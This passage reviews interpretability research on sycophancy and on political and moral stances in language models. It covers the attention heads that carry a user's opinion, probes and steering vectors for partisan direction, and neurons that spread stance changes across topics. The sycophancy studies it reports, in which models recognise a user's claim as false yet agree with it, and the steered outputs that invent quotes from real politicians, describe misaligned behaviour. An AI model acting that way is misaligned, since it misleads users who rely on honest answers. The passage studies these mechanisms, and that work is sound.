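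In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) identified attention heads that carry the user's opinion. They used science questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly alone but got wrong when the user named another option. They ran each question with and without the user's opinion, then replaced the final token's state in the first run with its state from the second, one layer at a time. The correct answer began to recover at about layer 12, although the model did not retrieve an answer until layer 17.

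As a control, the researchers swapped the letters of two options without stating an opinion, so the model had to choose a different letter to stay correct. Replacing the model's state then had almost no effect before layer 17, so the effect seen in those layers came from the opinion. Switching off a small set of these early "opinion heads" removed most of the agreement and barely affected accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

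Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same when the model answered trivia questions in its own words. Eight were the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen the lightest and most abundant element. Only four were the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?" In that case, several of the other heads carried the model's original answer, apparently to suppress it. Two objections with the same flip rate can work through different parts of the model.

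*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studied passages that argued for a wrong option. In Llama 3, one attention head in layer 17 had by far the largest effect. It copies whichever option it attends to, which is the correct one in a neutral prompt and the wrong one after a successful argument. Earlier heads detect keywords in the passage and redirect that head's attention. The researchers found the same mechanism in three other model families, with feed-forward blocks playing a much smaller part.

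The same head outputs both answers, which is further evidence against a strict division between memory heads and context heads. Its output also switches abruptly from one option to the other instead of changing gradually. This may be because multiple-choice questions give the head only four options to copy, so the result doesn't show that a free-text position on a policy would change as abruptly.

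Attention patterns alone may not show which heads affect a model's answer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that certain middle-layer heads attend more to a user's disagreement just before the model answers again. But in *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), removing the head whose attention shifted most when the model had a sycophantic persona changed the output little.

A model that agrees with a false claim may still represent it internally as false. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) found that some attention heads in twelve open models respond to false statements both in isolation and when a user asserts them. Switching these heads off in Gemma 2 2B raised its agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements went from 69% to 70%.

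Pandey concludes that models detect the error and agree anyway. The unchanged accuracy suggests that other parts of Gemma can also distinguish true statements from false ones, so these heads seem to matter more for resisting the user than for answering correctly.

### Confidence and post-training

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested whether confidence protects models' answers to multiple-choice questions from hints towards a wrong option. Confidence predicted only moderately which answers would survive. Given one answer that flipped and one that didn't, the model had been more confident in the one that didn't about 69% of the time. Changing the models' internal activity to raise their confidence had no consistent effect on whether they gave way. Confident answers may therefore be robust because of something that accompanies confidence, such as more exposure in training,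 rather than confidence itself.

The models also gave little weight to the user's reliability. When the user suggested an option but admitted to knowing nothing about the topic and being almost certainly wrong, Gemma 2 2B chose that option 71% of the time, compared with 14% without the suggestion.

In three models, replacing the outputs of eight attention heads with their values from a prompt without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the hint had changed. These heads were already present in base models, which often followed hints in plain text. In a chat format, the Llama 3.1 8B base model rarely answered correctly, so there were few correct answers for a hint to change. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints, it followed hints in chat at least as often as a version fine-tuned on 939,000 examples.

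The final stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. For two pairs of models, the researchers swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the versions from before and after this stage. When the hints were suggested answers, the swap moved each version 61% to 73% of the way to the other's behaviour. Post-training seems to have changed how strongly the models used a mechanism that pretraining had already created.

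Post-training does not always make models more compliant. When Gupta and colleagues tested six models in plain text before and after post-training, four followed hints less afterward. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the effect also varied between models when they used false documents. Post-training lowered the use of memory by an average of 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 in the instruction-tuned version of Ministral 3.

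In Gemma 2 2B, weakening attention to the hint removed 75% of the errors that wrong hints had added, but also 76% of the accuracy that correct hints had added. The eight heads also contributed only modestly to free-text answers. This doesn't necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues' trivia result, because the two teams selected their heads differently, and some of the heads Gupta and colleagues found attend mainly to option letters.

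### Are contested stances settled by the same parts?

Most of these experiments use capital cities, trivia or exam questions, and most of the detailed work is on models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Pandey's study, however, includes models with up to 72 billion parameters and also tests agreement and disagreement on contested claims that have no factual answer.

In five models, the heads that responded most to agreement on contested claims overlapped with the factual heads far more than expected by chance. But the two sets of heads added to the residual stream in nearly unrelated directions. The cosine between these directions was below 0.14 in absolute value, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means parallel. An intervention on the factual direction could therefore help a model stick to its correct answer about the capital of Australia without making its stance on euthanasia more stable.

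A model's memory may also support both sides of a topic. Suppose recall adds 5 to the score for supporting equal pay and nothing to the score for opposing it, but for legal euthanasia it adds 4 to the supporting score and 3 to the opposing one. If a user's opinion then adds 2 to each opposing score, support for equal pay falls only from 99% to 95%, while support for legal euthanasia falls from 73% to 27%. The same heads and an equally strong push from the user could therefore leave one stance nearly unchanged and reverse the other. None of these experiments has measured whether recall on contested topics is divided this way.

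## Probing and steering studies of political and moral stances

Most experiments on memory and context use questions for which the model has learned one answer. Researchers studying stances have instead looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates left-wing from right-wing positions on many topics at once. Shifting the activations along such a direction could change answers about taxes, guns and abortion together. If the stance on each topic also depends on activations specific to that topic, some stances could stay the same while others change.

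### How probes and steering vectors work

To train a linear probe, researchers run a model on labelled texts, such as liberal and conservative essays, and record its activations at one point in the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, the residual stream at each layer is a list *h* of 4,096 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

probability of "conservative" = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

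Training adjusts the probe's weights *w* and constant *b* until its probabilities match the labels, and leaves the language model unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on texts it hasn't seen. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and texts whose activations lie further along it get higher scores.

A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model writes. The simplest kind is a difference between two averages:

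*v* = average activation for conservative texts − average activation for liberal texts

new activation = old activation + α × *v*

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model towards the liberal side.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. If the conservative essays mention Texas more often, the probe could do well by detecting Texas, which may have no effect on what the model says about taxes. The probes on planted facts had a similar problem when they seemed to pick up the style of the documents. A probe that does detect politics may only detect the politics of the person whose words the model is reading. An assistant that never takes sides still has to recognise a Republican's speech as Republican to summarise it well.

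Steering is a better test than probing of whether a model uses a representation, because researchers change the activations and check whether the answers change too. The results can still mislead, since a large change may put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce.

### A left–right direction

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, probed the attention heads of three open models, including the chat version of Llama 2 7B. They measured ideology with DW-NOMINATE, a scale that places American lawmakers between liberal and conservative based on their votes. They found linear representations in which similar political perspectives lie close together. Adding the probes' directions to the attention heads shifted the models along the same scale. Because the scale gives each lawmaker a single number, a shift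 along it doesn't show whether a model moved as far on abortion as on taxes.

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, trained a probe on every attention head of Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts. The best probe, on head 19 of layer 30, had an accuracy of 0.90. They then steered the 256 most responsive heads, a quarter of the total, using the difference between each head's average activations on the liberal and conservative texts. They measured the effect on the 62 statements of the Political Compass, using 11 prompt wordings. In English, the answers moved in the intended direction with all 11.

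The same vectors, made from English texts, also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, but made many of those answers unusable. When Gurgurov and colleagues steered the model towards liberal positions in Turkish, at the strength they had used for English, the average number of unusable answers rose from 0.6 to 32.8 out of 62. The Turkish result is therefore based on less than half of the test. The test's two axes also average over subjects as different as trade, religion and sex, so they can't show differences between topics.

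A model's stances can differ between languages even when the same steering direction works in several of them. Without steering, the multilingual model Aya Expanse 32B gave significantly different answers on the social axis in 53 of 91 language pairs. Within each language, its answers varied little between wordings.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained probes on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to predict each member's party from the activations at each of the 32 layers of the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B. Tam measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was near 0.5 in the first few layers, passed 0.92 by layer 14 and was 0.935 at layer 18.

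When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. At layer 18, the two parties' scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow bell curves, a simple cut-off would sort about 83% of the tweets correctly, so the activations contain more information about the author's party than the model's answers show. These results measure how well the model recognises other people's politics, not which side it takes.

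Tam also used *sparse autoencoders*, which rebuild each activation from a few active features out of a much larger set. These features are often easier to interpret than the original activations because many respond to one recognisable subject. With 64 features active at a time, a probe at layer 18 reached an AUC of 0.911, slightly below the 0.935 from the full activations.

Some of these features were tied to particular issues. One responded to tweets about voting rights and democracy, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all by Democrats. Another responded to attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and its top 30 were all by Republicans. The apparent single left–right direction may therefore be partly a sum of narrower ones.

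### Steering along the party direction

Tam steered the model on 150 prompts by strengthening the party direction at layer 18 or removing it. The model wrote that Medicare for All would give every American comprehensive insurance when steered left, and called the policy a nightmare for taxpayers when steered right. It also invented quotations and attributed them to real politicians from the matching side.

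Steering didn't shift the model's answers in the intended direction on other topics. On repealing Obamacare, the model gave answers against repeal whether Tam steered it left or right, and only the cited sources changed. On adding justices to the Supreme Court, which Republicans generally oppose, steering left produced a warning about a threat to democracy, while steering right produced an argument that the change would be constitutional. These are two of the four policy questions among Tam's main examples, so it is too strong to claim that steering reliably reverses stances.

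Removing the direction also had uneven effects. The model answered a prompt about Bernie Sanders with a neutral biography, but it still described Medicare for All as a step back for patient care. Tam suggests that some topics may lie closer to the direction than others, which would make the model's stances on them depend on it more. The paper gives examples rather than a score for each topic, so this suggestion remains untested.

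*The Neutral Mask* (2026) applied the same layer-18 direction to both the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. According to its subtitle, alignment training is shallow and leaves the partisan structure intact. This would fit the finding that OLMo 3's leanings were present before post-training. But a model needs a representation of partisan language to understand political text, so post-training could leave that representation intact and still change which side the model's answers favor.

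In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues warn that a single axis can also confound distinct political concepts, and they use several dimensions instead. For example, a libertarian who wants lower taxes and legal abortion has no obvious place on a left-right axis.

### Neurons for one topic and neurons for all

The most direct evidence on individual topics comes from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*. They studied two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their training data had about 6,000 questions on crime and guns, the economy, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning reply. One question is whether the criminal justice system treats black people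 less fairly. The left-leaning reply describes systemic bias, and the right-leaning reply is that people should avoid generalising and judge each case on its evidence.

For each topic, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on the left-leaning replies and another on the right-leaning ones. They ran both copies on the same text and recorded the activations of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks, each of which computes one number for every token. They then scored each neuron by how much it differed between the two copies:

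score = √(average of (activation in right-leaning copy − activation in left-leaning copy)²)

They kept roughly the top 5% of neurons for each of the six topics. Neurons on all six lists counted as *general political neurons*, and the rest as *topic-specific neurons*. General neurons made up about 4.35% of all neurons and topic-specific ones about 0.65%. If each list holds 5% of the neurons, about 87% of every list is common to all six topics, whereas six unrelated lists of that size would have almost no neurons in common.

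The overlap could arise because the score uses raw differences, so a neuron whose activations are always large may rank high after any kind of fine-tuning, political or not. Comparing copies trained on formal and casual replies would show how many of the "political" neurons rank high for this reason. The topic-specific label is also loose, because a neuron that appears on five of the six lists counts as specific to each of those five topics.

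### What happened when the researchers altered the neurons

The next test was *activation patching*, which copies activations from one model into another. Zhang and colleagues recorded the selected neurons' activations in a right-leaning copy of the model and inserted them into the original while it wrote answers. GPT-4o mini classified each answer as left-leaning (−1) or right-leaning (+1), and the average score was used as the measure of the model's stance.

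Patching the general neurons moved the answers to the right on all the topics. Patching the neurons for one topic moved the answers on that topic and shifted the others only slightly. The pattern held in all four models. This result is better evidence for the two kinds of neuron than the overlap between the lists, because a neuron with large but irrelevant activations would be unlikely to change stances on one topic in particular.

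Most of the neurons were in the last layers. They may carry an answer that earlier layers have already computed, in which case copying them transfers the answer without showing where the stance comes from. The prompts also asked for replies that conveyed a political leaning, and the classifier had no neutral category. The results therefore provide little evidence about an assistant that normally declines to take a side.

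### How training on one topic spread to others

The researchers who compiled the questions had already found in 2024 that training a model on one political topic shifts its answers on others. Zhang and colleagues measured this spillover by fine-tuning models on right-leaning replies about one topic and testing them on the other five:

spillover = √(average of (stance after − stance before)² over the other five topics)

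They repeated the training with the general neurons frozen, so that training couldn't change the weights on those neurons' outputs. As a control, they froze randomly chosen neurons instead. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training topic | Original stance on it | Spillover | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | −0.23 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
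| Race | −0.78 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Economy | −0.78 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Immigration | −0.39 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Gender | −0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Science | −0.21 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

These are large effects on a scale from −1 to 1. Before training on crime, the model's average stance on the other five topics was −0.55. If all five moved by the same amount, a spillover of 0.85 would raise the average to 0.30. The model's answers would shift from mostly left-leaning to mostly right-leaning, though it had seen no new examples on those topics.

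In all four models, training on crime and on the economy affected stances on other topics most, and training on gender affected them least. Each figure excludes the topic used for training, so these results don't measure how hard it is to change stances on gender itself.

A likely reason for the spread is that a model can fit the examples in two ways. It can learn each right-leaning position on crime separately, or it can learn to write as a conservative would. In pretraining text, the same writers often hold conservative views on both crime and taxes, so learning to write as a conservative also changes what the model writes about taxes. Liu and colleagues' models likewise extended a party's answers to survey questions absent from their training data.

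Freezing the general neurons reduced spillover in all 24 combinations of model and topic, and the models still learned the new stance on the training topic. The paper reports an average reduction of about 20%. For three of the four models, that figure matches the absolute drop in the spillover score, which was 0.207 for Llama 3.1 8B. As a share of the original spillover, the reduction was 33% for Llama 3.1 8B and between 35% and 40% for the other models.

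At least 60% of the spillover remained. Training could still change the attention heads and the other neurons, including parts that determine when the general neurons become active. For Llama 3.1 8B, freezing helped more after training on crime (a 49% reduction) than after training on science (8%).

Freezing more neurons eventually made the spillover worse. With crime as the training topic, the figure for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.43 at the 5% threshold to 0.70 at 25%. Zhang and colleagues say this is because a looser threshold separates the two kinds of neuron less precisely. But the larger set includes every neuron in the smaller one, so the original general neurons were still frozen. Training may instead have shifted the change into attention weights that serve every topic. Either way, a stance can't spread only through the general neurons.

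### What a shared direction would mean for stability

The simplest model that combines a shared direction with topic-specific parts is

log-odds of a left-wing answer = topic part + weight × shared lean

Suppose the shared lean is 1. Equal pay has a topic part of 4 and a weight of 0.5, while gun control has a topic part of 0 and a weight of 2. The model then supports equal pay 99% of the time and gun control 88% of the time. If a user's politics, a system prompt or fine-tuning on taxes moves the shared lean to −1, support for equal pay falls to 97%, while support for gun control falls to 12%.

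Both stances would look fairly firm in a survey without political cues. Their difference in robustness would show only if something moved the shared lean. An argument about guns alone could change the topic part for gun control without moving the shared lean. A stance could therefore resist partisan cues but change in response to a good argument, or the reverse.

Explaining several results from earlier sections requires substantial topic parts. GPT's answers followed the user's side closely on abortion but hardly at all on climate change. Both issues divide the American parties, so a shared lean with similar weights on the two issues would have moved the answers on both. After xAI's updates in July 2025, Grok's answers moved right on the economy and left on many social issues. A single push would not do that unless some weights were negative. The models that Ceron and colleagues tested in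 2024 favoured law and order as well as a bigger welfare state.

Euthanasia may depend on the shared direction even less. The party direction comes from what members of Congress tweet about, and the parties seldom clash over euthanasia there. If euthanasia has little weight on that direction, the variation in models' answers about it has to come from the topic part, and party cues would be a poor test of how stable the stance is.

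### The best probe may be a poor lever

This picture holds only if the model's answers depend on the direction a probe finds, and sometimes they don't. To see why, suppose that, on average, conservative and liberal texts differ by 2 on one feature and by 1 on another. Within each group, the first feature has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25.

The difference between the averages is (2, 1), which points mainly along the first feature. The best linear classifier divides each difference by its feature's variance, which gives (0.5, 4) and points mainly along the second. If the features are independent and follow bell curves, the classifier's direction has an AUC of 0.94, while the plain difference has an AUC of 0.81. But steering along the classifier's direction mostly changes the second feature, where the two groups' averages differ less.

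Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They set the steering strength for each direction so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for probing was. In a sweep across layers, this held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

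For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the plain difference's effect on the models' answers, but for sentiment it steered them about as well.

Sadeghi and Becker's result offers another explanation for Tam's uneven results, although they did not test politics. Tam steered along the probe's direction, which had an AUC of 0.945 on the full set of tweets, while the plain difference had an AUC of only 0.715. A gap that large means the two directions differed substantially, so the topics that didn't respond may have needed steering along a different direction. Kim, Evans and Schein also steered with probe weights, while Gurgurov and colleagues used plain differences.

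Even the plain difference fails when the model stores information in a form that its output layer can't easily decode. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) predicted which concepts would respond to steering by measuring how often the logit lens gave the right word at each layer. Across 24 pairs of concepts in five models, the rank correlation between this accuracy and the effect of steering was 0.86 to 0.91. Continents had high accuracy and were easy to steer, while odd and even numbers had near-zero accuracy and barely responded to steering.

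In Gemma 2 2B, a more flexible probe recovered all five of Billa's main kinds of answer at layer 15 more than 70% of the time. The logit lens got none right at that layer and steering there had no effect, so the information was present but not in a usable form. Billa tested only questions with one-word answers, such as capitals and sums, and a stance that a model expresses over several paragraphs may behave differently.

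### Why steering fails on some questions

A steering vector can work on average and still push some answers the wrong way. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about its personality, potentially dangerous behaviour, and attitudes to politics and ethics. For each set, the steering vector was the average difference between the model's activations with the target answer filled in and those with the opposite answer.

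Steering made the target answer less likely on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% in individual sets. Braun tried seven ways of wording the examples behind the vectors, including instructions and worked examples, and none was consistently better. The resulting vectors differed in direction but tended to succeed and fail on the same sets.

Two measurements predicted success. In the sets that were easy to steer, the differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions, so their average represented most of them well. The activations for the two answers also lay further apart along the steering direction, as measured by

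separation = distance between the two averages / √(average variance of the two groups)

In the sets that were hard to steer, the two groups overlapped along the steering direction, but a trained classifier could find another direction that separated them almost completely.

The same explanation may apply to contested policies. A model could represent euthanasia's legality, morality and risks clearly, but each along a different direction. Averaging these directions would produce a weak steering vector, so the model could be hard to steer on euthanasia as a whole and still give inconsistent answers about it.

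Clear separation between left and right positions inside a model isn't evidence that its stance is robust. In Braun's experiments, the behaviours with the clearest internal directions were the easiest to change, because those directions gave the researchers a more effective way to steer the model. A partisan cue might likewise have a large effect on topics where the model represents left and right very differently.

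### Confidence and resistance to argument

No published study seems to have measured a model's internal separation or confidence on a range of contested topics and then argued with the model to see which stances it kept. Researchers have studied moral stances less than political ones. The probes described here target parties and ideologies, and no one seems to have built a comparable probe for positions on questions such as euthanasia and also tested those positions against arguments.

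The closest evidence comes from factual questions. Gupta, Zhang and Jin found that a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions only moderately predicted whether it would keep its answer after a misleading hint. Sadeghi and Becker found a larger difference between confident and uncertain errors when they steered models internally instead of giving them a hint. They asked three models 4,000 questions from PopQA, taking the most likely answer once and a randomly sampled answer five times. If none of these answers was correct, they called the error *confident* when at least four of the samples matched the most likely answer and *uncertain* when at most two did.

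They then steered the models towards admitting that they didn't know.

| Model | More "don't know" replies, uncertain errors | More "don't know" replies, confident errors | Uncertain errors, random push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +44 points | +5 points | +7 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +30 points | +4 points | +9 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | +18 points | +2 points | +1 point |

An answer that a model repeats across samples is therefore much harder to change in this way, even when it is wrong. The last column shows that a push in a random direction also made the model admit ignorance in some cases where it had been uncertain and wrong. Stronger random pushes affected uncertain answers more than confident ones. If stances behave similarly, an argument, an instruction or random noise would change a weakly held one.
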